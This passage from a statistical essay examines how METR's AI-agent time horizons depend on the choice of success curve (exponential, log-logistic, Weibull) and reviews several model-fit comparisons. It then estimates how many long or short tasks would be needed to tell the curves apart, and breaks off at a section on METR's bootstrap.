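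The difference between the curves matters for forecasts. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months and the shape of the curve stays the same, every other horizon doubles at the same pace. Agents would then reach 99% success on tasks of a given length a fixed time after reaching 50%. Ord put this delay at about four years for the exponential curve. For the agent in the example, the delay is 3.6 years on the exponential curve, 4.5 years on the log-logistic and 5.1 years on the Weibull. If the 99% horizons of the last two curves differed twentyfold, their delays would differ by two and a half years. With a shorter doubling time, all these delays would shrink in proportion.

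METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same pace. Even if that is right, we would know only how fast the 99% horizon is growing, not whether it is now 70 seconds or 3.5 seconds.

A small background rate of failure could matter as much as the choice of curve. In one of its alternative fits, METR multiplied the logistic success rate by 0.995, so that an agent fails even the easiest tasks one time in 200. METR based this figure loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. Making the same change to the log-logistic curve in the example cuts its 99% horizon from 70 to about 31 seconds, slightly less than the Weibull value. The agent then has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 99.5%.

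Extending METR's curves to 99% reliability can give a stronger model a shorter horizon than a weaker one. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, and extending it gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The same method gives roughly 36 seconds for the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested on the earlier suite. Opus 4.6 may really fail more than 1% of half-minute tasks, or a few odd failures may have made its curve too flat.

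METR tested how much the failures on easy tasks matter by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. On this steeper curve, the 99% horizon would be at least about 4 minutes, which is at least 12 times as long as before.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would avoid having to choose a curve, but it would require very short tasks. In the example, the 99% horizon is 70 seconds under the log-logistic curve and 35 seconds under the Weibull. METR's single-step tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and its other tasks start at about a minute. The Weibull horizon therefore falls in the gap between the two groups of tasks, and the log-logistic horizon is just above that gap.

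Human times are also a poor guide to difficulty on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On tasks of about a minute, that share could be even larger. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon partly because such short tasks are hard to design and time.

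## Which curve fits the existing data best?

There is little direct evidence on very long tasks and very high success rates, so the choice of curve depends on how well each one fits METR's existing results. Kwa and colleagues fitted logistic curves to those results without comparing them with other shapes. Four analyses tested alternatives between May 2025 and October 2026. They count against the plain exponential curve but do not show whether the log-logistic or the Weibull fits better.

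### Exponential curves drawn by eye

Ord made the first comparison in May 2025. METR's paper has a bar chart for each of six agents, showing its success rate on tasks of different lengths, with a logistic curve drawn through the bars. Ord drew an exponential curve over each chart. It matched the bars better than METR's curve for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two about equally good overall. He gave no measure of fit and called for a formal statistical test.

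Readers can learn little about long tasks from a chart like this. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull curve gives a 3% success rate on 40-hour tasks and the exponential curve gives 0.1%, which look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 100%.

The exponential curve also fit a separate dataset fairly well. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt used 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. They measured each problem's length as the average time of the five fastest human solvers.

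On an exponential curve, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as tasks get longer. Holmes and Schmitt grouped the results into bins and measured the fit to such a line with R², the share of the variation between bins that the line accounts for. The median R² was 0.92 for the 22 best-covered configurations, which they call moderate support. Binning averages out much of the scatter between individual problems, so it tends to raise R². A high R² for the exponential curve also doesn't show that another curve would fit worse.

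### Likelihood and the Bayesian information criterion

A formal test needs a common measure of fit. The usual one is the likelihood, which is the probability that a curve gives to the results that actually occurred. Take the agent with a 4-hour horizon from the previous section, and suppose it tries three tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours. If the runs are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the three results:

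| Results | Exponential | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the 1-hour and 4-hour tasks, fails the 16-hour task | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Passes all three | 2.6% | 8.9% | 6.2% |

If the agent fails the 16-hour task, the exponential curve fits best. If it passes, the results are 3.4 times as probable under the log-logistic curve as under the exponential, but only 1.4 times as probable as under the Weibull. A few results like this can therefore provide strong evidence against an exponential curve but little evidence for choosing between the log-logistic and the Weibull.

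Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a long product into a sum. They fit a curve by choosing its adjustable numbers to make this sum as high as possible.

Comparing an exponential curve with a Weibull by likelihood alone is unfair because the Weibull has an extra adjustable parameter, k. An exponential curve is a Weibull with k = 1, so the best Weibull fit always has at least as high a likelihood as the best exponential fit, even if the true curve is exponential.

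The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

In this formula, m is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the curve can reach. A lower BIC is better. With 228 observations, one for each task in TH1.1, the extra parameter in the Weibull curve adds ln 228, or about 5.4, to its BIC. The Weibull curve therefore gets the better BIC only if it makes the results more than about 15 times as probable as the exponential curve does. If n counts six runs on each task instead, the factor rises to 37. Repeated runs on a task tend to have the same result, so neither count is quite right.

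The BIC penalty, m ln n, is the same for the Weibull and log-logistic curves because both have two adjustable numbers and are fitted to the same results. For a single agent, the BIC therefore favours the curve with the higher likelihood.

These two curves are also not nested, since no value of b turns a log-logistic curve into a Weibull. With nested curves, an analyst can estimate k and check whether it differs from 1. Here there is no equivalent parameter to test, so the analyst can only compare how well the two curves fit.

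### Hamilton's fits for individual agents

In January 2026, Hamilton fitted both curves to METR's data for each agent. The BIC favoured the Weibull curve for 7 agents and the logistic curve for 7. He also ran a hierarchical fit, which estimates all the agents' curves together and assumes that they resemble one another, so the estimates for agents with little data draw on data from the rest. In that fit, the BIC slightly favoured the logistic curve. He repeated the analysis in February after METR released new data, and the two curves again fitted about equally well.

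If chance decided which curve fit each agent better, we would expect an even split. With fair coin tosses, a split of 10 to 4 or wider would still occur about 18% of the time. Lopsided splits are even more likely in METR's data because the agents attempted largely the same tasks, so a few unusual tasks can make the same curve fit better for several agents.

Hamilton's estimates of k were clearer. All were below 1, so the fitted hazard falls as tasks get longer. The strongest agents had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and Ord describes the agents as clustering around 0.6. Hamilton found no clear link between k and model size. As agents improved, their curves moved towards longer tasks but kept roughly the same shape.

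Ord pointed out that the Weibull curve's better fit alone would not have counted against the exponential, because the exponential is a Weibull with k = 1. He gave up his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate because k was significantly below 1 for every agent.

That evidence is good, but weaker than it first appears. Hamilton estimated the uncertainty in k by bootstrapping, or refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. He resampled individual runs, and found similar results when he resampled tasks. METR also resamples whole task families, because an agent that passes one task in a family often passes the others. Hamilton did not, so his ranges for k are probably too narrow. The agents' results are not independent either, because the agents shared tasks, so 14 low values of k are less convincing than they would be if each agent had faced different tasks.

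Errors in the task lengths can also push k down. If some tasks recorded as 8 hours really take 2, an agent will pass more "8-hour" tasks than it should, and the fitted curve will be too flat. For an agent whose true curve is exactly exponential (k = 1), we estimate that the fitted k would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 if every recorded length were as uncertain as METR's expert estimates. Most lengths in the suite are better known than that, so these errors probably explain only part of the gap between 1 and 0.6.

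The values of k for individual agents are noisy too. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, and so a flat curve, because its 50% horizon was very long for its time but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to those of other agents, which puzzled Ord, who suspected there was too little data. Hamilton himself warned of overfitting, in which a curve follows accidents in the data, especially for early models that failed almost every task.

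### What the fitted slopes have in common

The log-logistic fits tell a similar story about steepness. At the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve with slope b is as steep as a Weibull curve with a k of about 0.72 times b. METR's average b of 0.87 therefore corresponds to a k of about 0.63, close to Ord's figure. (Matching the curves at the 80% horizon as well gives a k of about 0.7, as in the earlier example.)

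Some agents have steeper curves. On TH1, Zhao estimated b above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. Those two values correspond to k of 0.77 and 0.80, still inside Hamilton's range for the strongest agents. On TH1.1, only 1 of 20 models had b above 1. The two sets contain different models as well as different tasks, so the change of suite may not be the only reason for the drop.

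An exponential curve would be close for GPT-5 on TH1. With a b of 1.11, the 80% horizon is 29% as long as the 50% horizon, compared with 32% on an exponential curve. On TH1.1, where a b of 0.87 is typical, the 80% horizon is only about 20% as long. The evidence against the exponential curve is therefore stronger on the newer suite and for most agents, but it is not equally strong for every agent.

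These slopes also show that two curves can fit about equally well even when the hazard on short tasks rises under one and falls under the other. With a b of 1.11 and GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the log-logistic hazard rises until a task length of about 19 minutes and then falls. On a Weibull curve of the same steepness, with a k of 0.80, the hazard falls at every task length.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

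Likelihood and BIC score a curve on the same results the analyst used to fit it. Cross-validation is a stricter test, in which the analyst fits the curve to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest. A curve that fits chance patterns in one set of tasks will do worse on tasks it was not fitted to.

In March 2026, Barry used this method for METR. He left out one agent's results on one task family, fitted the curve to the agent's other results, and predicted its success rates on the missing family. He repeated this for every combination of the 20 agents and about 80 families, which took roughly 1,600 fits for each type of curve. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the agent's results on other tasks in the same family can reveal how it will do on the missing one.

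Barry scored the predictions by squared error and by log score. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the curve's predicted probability of the actual result. Lower is better for both.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an agent fails an easy task, a curve that predicted success with 90% probability gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. A curve that predicted success with 99.9% probability gets a Brier score of almost 1 and a log score of 6.9. The log score is therefore far more sensitive to surprising failures on very short tasks and surprising successes on very long ones.

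This sensitivity also affects how METR fits its curve, since maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the total log score on the data used for the fit. Barry gives the example of a group of tasks on which a curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages only 90%. Those few failures can flatten the agent's whole curve. Some of the alternatives that Barry tried were meant to prevent this:

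| Alternative | How it works |
|---|---|
| Logistic with a shared slope | All agents have the same slope, and only their horizons differ |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Success never exceeds 99.5%, even on trivial tasks |
| Beta-binomial logistic | Adds to the ceiling a common chance of success for an agent's repeated runs on one task |
| Cauchy | Replaces the logistic curve with one that has extremely heavy tails |
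| Weibull | Uses the same curve as Hamilton |
| Least-squares logistic and Cauchy | Minimises squared error instead of maximising likelihood |
| LOESS | Fits a separate straight line around each task length, giving nearby tasks more weight |
| Monotone spline and isotonic fit | Allow any shape that never rises as tasks get longer |
| Rolling average | Averages the results of all tasks within a factor of two in length |

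The logistic curve with a shared slope did best on both scores. LOESS, the Weibull curve, METR's standard logistic curve and the version with a ceiling all did similarly well. Barry did not list the Cauchy curve in this group, which is mild evidence against tails as heavy as the Cauchy's.

The idea of a shared slope came from a mistake in METR's software. Until March 2026, the software included a penalty that pulled every agent's slope towards zero, which made the curves slightly too flat. Barry saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but thought it could make sense to pull them towards their average. The predictions kept improving as this pull got stronger, so Barry included the extreme case in which every agent has the same slope.

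A shared slope can work even if the agents' true slopes differ. One agent's results give only a rough estimate of its slope, and a few odd failures can change that estimate a lot. A shared slope is slightly wrong for each agent but much less noisy, because it is estimated from all the agents' results. Barry concluded that the added noise from estimating separate slopes outweighs the benefit. This fits Hamilton's finding that k is similar across agents, and Ord's suspicion that the surprising estimate for Opus 4.5 was noise.

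Barry tried a shared slope only with the logistic curve, so this result does not show that the logistic curve fits better than the Weibull. A Weibull curve with one k for all agents might have improved just as much, and would have been a fairer comparison. When each agent had its own steepness, the two curves fit about equally well. Barry also cautioned that little time went into each alternative, so some may not be set up as well as they could be.

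Barry did not include the plain exponential curve in the comparison. It has only one adjustable number per agent, so, like the shared-slope logistic, it avoids the noise of fitting a separate slope for each agent. Cross-validation would have shown whether that advantage makes up for its less flexible shape.

### A shared spline

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used the shared-slope logistic as their baseline, with data from 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. The shared-slope logistic did better than METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 scores, which confirms Barry's result on a larger set of models.

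The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption. Their first new fit has the form

log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the task length and a is the agent's ability. If f is a straight line, this is simply the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces that join at chosen points. They required only that it never falls, so longer tasks can never be easier on average.

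Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each agent. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why they did not beat the simpler fits. When the agents share one spline, results from all 26 help determine its shape, and only one number varies by agent.

### An item-response fit

The second new fit is an item-response model, like those exam designers use. It estimates each task's difficulty from the agents' results, whereas METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

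In this fit, a task's difficulty is the sum of three parts. The first is a spline function of task length, like the one above. The second is shared by all tasks in a family, and the third is specific to the task. The second and third are random, and their typical size can change with task length. If most agents do surprisingly badly on a 20-minute task, the random parts can account for its being hard for its length without bending the whole curve.

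The fit also accounts for how repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Without this correction, eight runs on one task would count almost as much as single runs on eight different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties a new task of a given length could have, so their success curve still gives an agent's average success rate at each length.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss had already fitted a similar model to METR's data, assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length. This seemed a decent approximation, although tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. Moss also used model-selection scores to compare several curves for how agents' abilities grow over time. These curves fitted about equally well, but the comparison doesn't help in choosing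 between the log-logistic curve and the Weibull.

### Twelve scores and a flat stretch

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. For each fit they calculated the log score, the Brier score and two elementary scores that directly test the 50% and 80% horizons.

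For the 80% horizon, the elementary score gives a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. At a length where the agent's true success rate is 80%, a fifth of the runs fail, so the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the estimated horizon is longer than that length. If the estimated horizon is shorter, the penalty applies to the four fifths that succeed, and the average is also 0.16. For easier tasks, the average penalty is lower when the estimated horizon is longer than the task, and for harder tasks it is lower when the estimated horizon is shorter. The total penalty is therefore lowest on average when the estimated horizon is correct.

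Like the log and Brier scores, this is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each of the four scores with three sets of weights, for 12 scores in all. One set counts every task equally, another counts every task family equally, and METR's weighting lies in between.

Both new fits had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12. The improvement came mainly from tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, where the spline is nearly flat. For agents, a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Outside this range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

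The flat stretch may partly reflect the time people spend on instructions and submission in short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's fits cannot separate this effect from a real feature of software work.

A logistic curve cannot follow the flat stretch. This matters most for agents whose 50% horizons lie there, mainly those from the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Much of the improvement in the scores came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the difference between the fits was not distinguishable from zero, and it became clear only when Nguyen and Fithian pooled the agents.

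For the strongest agents, all three fits were nearly the same. The elementary scores show that the new fits had a fairly consistent advantage at success rates above about 40%, which means on tasks about as long as an agent's 50% horizon or shorter. The analysis therefore describes the middle and upper part of the curve better, but adds little about tasks that agents usually fail.

None of the three simple curves can be exactly right across the suite, because all of them fall steadily through the flat stretch. Still, the logistic curve is a good summary. Nguyen and Fithian compared the abilities from their item-response fit with METR's published horizons and found that, after rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

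### Why the log-logistic and Weibull curves remain tied

In these comparisons, the plain exponential curve fits METR's whole suite worse than a curve that falls more slowly on long tasks. As Ord noted, the hazard within each task could still be constant. Only Hamilton and Barry compared the log-logistic and Weibull curves directly. Hamilton found an even split, and a slight edge for the logistic curve in his hierarchical fit, while Barry found similar scores. Nguyen and Fithian tested neither the Weibull nor the exponential curve.

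The scores are averages over the whole suite, and most of the tasks have lengths at which the two curves agree. In TH1.1, 197 of the 228 tasks are shorter than 8 hours. Being badly wrong at 20 hours would therefore worsen a curve's average score only a little, and a slightly better fit at 20 minutes could easily make up the difference.

Cross-validation by family does not solve this problem. When an analyst leaves out a family of 10-hour tasks, other tasks of about 10 hours usually stay in the data, so the test shows how well a curve predicts new tasks of familiar lengths and much less about how well it predicts longer ones. A more relevant test would fit each curve only to tasks under, say, 2 hours and score its predictions for the longer tasks. Even that test could not compare the curves beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

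One possible way round the shortage of long tasks is to look at weaker agents, since more of the existing tasks are long relative to their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes, so a 4-hour task is 60 times as long as its horizon. With METR's average slope, a log-logistic curve gives GPT-4 a success rate of about 3% on such tasks, and a Weibull curve of the same steepness gives about 0.01%. Hamilton's chart for GPT-4o shows a similar gap on tasks of about 1,000 minutes (17 hours), where both success rates are low but differ by a large factor.

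Such results are hard to interpret. A few successes would seem to favour the log-logistic curve, but they could all come from one task that is unusually easy for AI models, or from a task that really takes 30 minutes rather than 4 hours. A Weibull curve with a lower k could also fit them, though it would fit somewhat worse at other task lengths. Applying the result to month-long tasks would also require assuming that the strongest agents' curves have the same shape as GPT-4's. The good fit of the shared slope supports that assumption only for the task lengths METR has tested.

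More flexible curves do not help beyond the data either. The type of spline that Nguyen and Fithian used continues as a straight line past its last data point. If someone extended their shared-spline fit to a month, the odds of success would again fall by a constant factor with each doubling of task length, as on a log-logistic curve. That pattern would come from how the spline works, not from results on long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue. Difficulty could level off again on longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

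## How many long tasks would separate the curves?

A task helps to separate two curves only if they predict different chances of success at its length. The log-logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree at the lengths of most of METR's tasks, so adding more tasks of similar length would do little to separate them. A small number of much longer tasks could do more, and we can estimate from the curves how many we would need. Except where a source is named, the figures below are original calculations for the agent with a 4-hour horizon.

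### What one result is worth

This agent's chance of passing a 16-hour task is 23.3% under the log-logistic curve and 15.9% under the Weibull curve, so a success is 1.46 times as probable under the log-logistic curve. A failure is 1.10 times as probable under the Weibull curve. Each failure is weaker evidence than a success, but failures happen more often, so the two kinds of result partly cancel out.

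To find the average effect, we weight the logarithm of each ratio by how often that result occurs. If the log-logistic curve is correct, this gives

0.233 × ln 1.46 − 0.767 × ln 1.10 ≈ 0.018

Each 16-hour result therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.018 on average, in favour of the correct curve.

| Task length | Log-logistic | Weibull | Average factor per result |
|---|---|---|---|
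| 1 hour | 76.7% | 77.0% | 1.00002 |
| 8 hours | 35.5% | 32.3% | 1.002 |
| 16 hours | 23.3% | 15.9% | 1.018 |
| 40 hours | 12.1% | 3.0% | 1.086 |

One 16-hour task does as much to separate the curves as almost 900 one-hour tasks, and one 40-hour task does as much as almost 4,000. Tasks of exactly 48 minutes or 4 hours don't help, because both curves give the same success rate at those lengths.

METR's TH1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Even if all 31 took 16 hours and were independent, the results would favour the correct curve by a factor of only about 1.8 on average. The agent would pass about 7 of them under the log-logistic curve and 5 under the Weibull, and chance alone often shifts such a count by 2.

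The exponential curve is easier to test. At 16 hours it gives a success rate of 6%, and each result multiplies the likelihood ratio between it and the log-logistic curve by about 1.16. The two curves also differ by 7 percentage points at 1 hour, where METR has many more tasks. Shifting the exponential curve's horizon can reduce the gap at one length, but not at every length at once. The existing data therefore count against the exponential curve, while the other two fit about equally well.

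### A sample-size calculation

Researchers commonly plan an experiment to have enough observations for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of rejecting the starting curve if that curve is correct, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the other curve is correct.

Let p₀ be the success rate under the starting curve and p₁ the rate under the other. If all the tasks have the same length and the agent attempts each of them once, the number needed is approximately

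n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single pass/fail result varies by chance.

For 16-hour tasks, with the Weibull as the starting curve, p₀ is 0.159 and p₁ is 0.233. The square roots are 0.366 and 0.422, so the top of the fraction is 0.716 + 0.356 = 1.072. The difference between the success rates is 0.0737. Dividing gives 14.5, and squaring that gives about 212 tasks.

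| Curves to separate | Task length | Tasks needed | Tasks needed if log-logistic is the starting curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull and log-logistic | 1 hour | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Weibull and log-logistic | 8 hours | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Weibull and log-logistic | 16 hours | 212 | 238 |
| Weibull and log-logistic | 40 hours | 45 | 74 |
| Exponential and log-logistic | 16 hours | 24 | 37 |

The formula underestimates the number of tasks needed when successes are rare, because the agent can pass only a whole number of tasks. Using exact binomial probabilities raises the estimate of 45 tasks to about 55 and the estimate of 24 to about 33. With 55 tasks of 40 hours, we would expect between 1 and 2 successes under the Weibull curve and between 6 and 7 under the log-logistic. Five or more successes would be enough to reject the Weibull.

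Using even longer tasks would not reduce the number needed by much. At 160 hours, a single success would be strong evidence against the Weibull curve, which gives it a chance of about 1 in 10,000. But the log-logistic curve gives only a 4% chance of success on each task, so it would take about 40 tasks to have an 80% chance of seeing at least one success. Having one person attempt each of those tasks once would take 6,400 hours, compared with 2,200 hours for 55 tasks of 40 hours. Even 2,200 hours is close to the 2,529 hours that METR's contractors and staff spent on all the baselines for TH1, where most tasks had several attempts.

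Separating the curves depends on a task's length relative to the agent's horizon, so the required lengths grow as agents improve. Testing an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape would take 120-hour tasks in place of 40-hour ones. TH1.1 stops at 30 hours, only two and a half times such an agent's horizon. At that length the curves give success rates of 31% and 27%, and separating them would take about 760 tasks.

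### Why the real numbers are higher

The calculation treats both curves as known, but the analyst has to estimate their steepness from the same kind of data. If the Weibull curve's k is 0.60 instead of 0.70, its success rate at 40 hours is 6% instead of 3%, and the number of tasks needed to separate the curves rises from 45 to 170. At 16 hours, the number rises from 212 to about 1,500.

Shorter tasks can help to estimate k, but it takes many of them. Lowering k to 0.60 reduces the success rate at 48 minutes from 80% to 77%. Detecting that difference with 48-minute tasks alone would take about 1,300 independent tasks.

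Errors in task lengths also make the curves harder to separate. Suppose one in ten of the tasks recorded as 40 hours actually takes 10 hours. Under the Weibull curve, the agent's success rate on the "40-hour" tasks rises from 3% to 5.4%, because it passes 27% of the mislabelled ones. If the analyst knows about these errors and allows for them, the test needs 72 tasks instead of 45. Otherwise, the extra successes look like evidence for the heavier log-logistic tail.

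ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widened the confidence intervals for agents' horizons in METR's existing data by 14%. Since such intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, making up for this would take about 30% more tasks. The effect could be larger for the longest tasks, because METR estimated most of their lengths instead of timing people.

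### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

Running an agent eight times on each long task is far cheaper than creating eight long tasks, but it provides much less information. An agent's results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder for it than others, and it behaves differently from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates these into the variance between tasks, σ_b², and the variance within tasks, σ_w². With n tasks and T runs on each, the variance of the average success rate is

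(σ_b² + σ_w²/T) / n

More runs reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If ρ is 0, repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one. If ρ is 1, the agent always gets the same result on the same task, so repeating it adds nothing. T runs on one task are worth T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ) single runs on different tasks.

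This correlation appears in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of runs that Nguyen and Fithian examined had identical results, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a large effect in another test, in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. If every run had the same 19.5% chance of success, about 18% of the tasks would have had eight identical results, but 73% did.

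Variation within tasks made up about 34% of the total variance in that experiment, so ρ was about 0.66. By the formula above, eight runs on one task were worth about 1.4 tasks, and an unlimited number of runs would have been worth only 1.5.

Results can be even more consistent for a strong agent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on 2 tasks, and never on the other 6. That puts ρ at about 0.93, so five runs on a task gave barely more information than one.

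These tasks varied in length, so some of the variance between them may reflect length. Neither figure applies directly to METR's long tasks. But all three sets of results suggest that after the first few runs, the money is better spent on another task.

Tasks in the same family are correlated too, and families in TH1.1 have up to 20 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian treated the family as the unit when calculating confidence intervals for their comparisons, which gave them 79 units instead of 228.

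Under METR's weighting, a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated ones, so matching 55 independent tasks would take roughly 110 tasks in families of four. The actual number depends on how similar the tasks are, and nobody has enough long tasks to measure that. Testing more agents on the same tasks has a similar limit, because a task that is unusually easy for one agent is often easy for the others.

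### The same problem with earthquakes and cities

Statisticians have faced this problem in other fields. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) examined 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow a power law, including the sizes of earthquakes, wars and cities. In the tail of a power law, the share of cases above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles, and the log-logistic curve does the same on very long tasks. One alternative that Clauset and his colleagues tested, the stretched exponential, is another name for the Weibull distribution, so their comparison is close to the one between METR's curve and Hamilton's.

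Their results follow the same pattern as those for agents. They could rule out a plain exponential in all but three datasets, but in most cases they could not decide between a power law and a stretched exponential. For the populations of US cities, the tail contained about 580 cities, which was plenty to reject the exponential. But the difference in fit between the other two curves was so small that chance would produce one at least as large 84% of the time.

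Some datasets did give a clear answer. The stretched exponential was strongly favoured for earthquakes, with about 11,700 observations in the tail, and ruled out for citations of scientific papers, with about 3,500. A large sample is not always necessary, since 139 bestselling books were enough to rule out the stretched exponential for book sales. In a simulation, though, samples of 100 were typically too small to reject a power law when the data came from an exponential distribution.

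The test Clauset and colleagues used could also improve comparisons of success curves. It divides the difference in log-likelihood between two curves by the size of the fluctuations expected from chance. If the result is close to zero, there is too little data to tell which curve is better. Comparing BIC values, as in Hamilton's count of 7 agents for each curve, does not show whether any individual difference is larger than chance would produce.

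The test assumes independent observations, as *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) points out in applying it to networks. For METR's data, an analyst would first have to add up the differences within each task family, then treat each family as one observation.

Researchers who study earthquakes or machine lifetimes can also measure each size or lifetime exactly, which METR cannot do. *The Inverse Weibull Survival Distribution and its Proper Application* (2013) reports simulations in which comparing likelihoods correctly identified an inverse Weibull distribution over a log-logistic one 78% of the time with 10 lifetimes and 93% of the time with 50. The inverse Weibull differs from Hamilton's distribution, so these percentages do not carry over to agents, but they show how informative exact lifetimes can be. If a machine breaks after 30 hours, we know that it could last 29 hours and could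 not last 31, whereas an agent's result on a 16-hour task is only a pass or a fail at that one length.

Clauset and colleagues also concluded that, even when two curves both fit the data, the choice between them can matter a great deal for anyone extrapolating far into the tail, for example to predict rare, very large earthquakes. Predicting success rates on month-long tasks involves the same kind of extrapolation.

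### Testing the short tail

Short tasks, which an agent should almost never fail, are much cheaper to create, but Hamilton estimated that comparing the curves there would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 fairly independent tasks. He gives the failure rate as 0.01% under both curves. One of the two figures must be a misprint, since no number of tasks could separate equal rates.

His estimate is still plausible. When the log-logistic curve puts our example agent's failure rate at 0.01%, the Weibull curve puts it at 0.037%, and the sample-size formula gives about 17,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart. However, the agent would reach these rates only on tasks that take a person about a third of a second, and it is hard to imagine such a task.

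Somewhat longer tasks would be more practical. At 70 seconds, the failure rates are 1% and 1.6%, and separating the curves would take about 2,500 tasks. In his note for METR, Kwa suggested using only 300 diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon. That many tasks could show roughly whether an agent is near 99% reliability, but not which curve is right, because we would expect 3 failures under one curve and about 5 under the other.

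Broken tasks would also make the curves harder to tell apart, since even 1 in 200 would change the success rate by almost as much as the two curves differ at 70 seconds.

Even a clear result on short tasks might not settle what happens on long ones because, as Hamilton notes, they differ in more than length. An agent might fail a one-minute task because it misread a word, and a one-month task because it chose a bad design in the first week. The Weibull curve could describe the first kind of failure well but not the second.

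### How short tasks affect the long end

METR's fitted curve has a single slope, so results on short tasks still affect its values for long ones. When Barry, in his analysis for METR, changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply.

The effect is even larger beyond the longest tasks. Extended to 160 hours, or four weeks of work, the original curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 18%, while the curve fitted to the improved record gives 7% or less. Better results on tasks of a few minutes therefore reduce the predicted success rate on a four-week project by more than half.

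A formula shows why easy tasks have so much influence. With the horizon h held fixed, a result on a task of length t changes the log-likelihood's slope with respect to b by

(result − p) × (ln h − ln t)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the curve's success rate. A failure on a one-minute task is far from what the curve predicts, and the task is also far from the 12-hour horizon on a logarithmic scale. For the original Opus 4.6 curve, the two factors multiply to about −6.5. A success on a 30-hour task gives only about −0.6. Both results make the curve flatter, but before METR's family weights, the failure on the one-minute task has about 11 times as much effect.

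More long tasks would counteract this, because a curve that was too flat would overpredict success on them. TH1.1 has almost no tasks well beyond Opus 4.6's horizon, so it has no data there to correct the slope. Barry found a substantial fall in the 50% horizon only for this agent. The other agents had shorter horizons, and enough tasks were longer than those horizons to constrain the curve.

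## How uncertain are the published time horizons?

METR gives a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in March 2026. The interval reflects only chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the agent's runs turned out, and excludes uncertainty from errors in the task lengths and from the choice of curve.

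### METR's bootstrap

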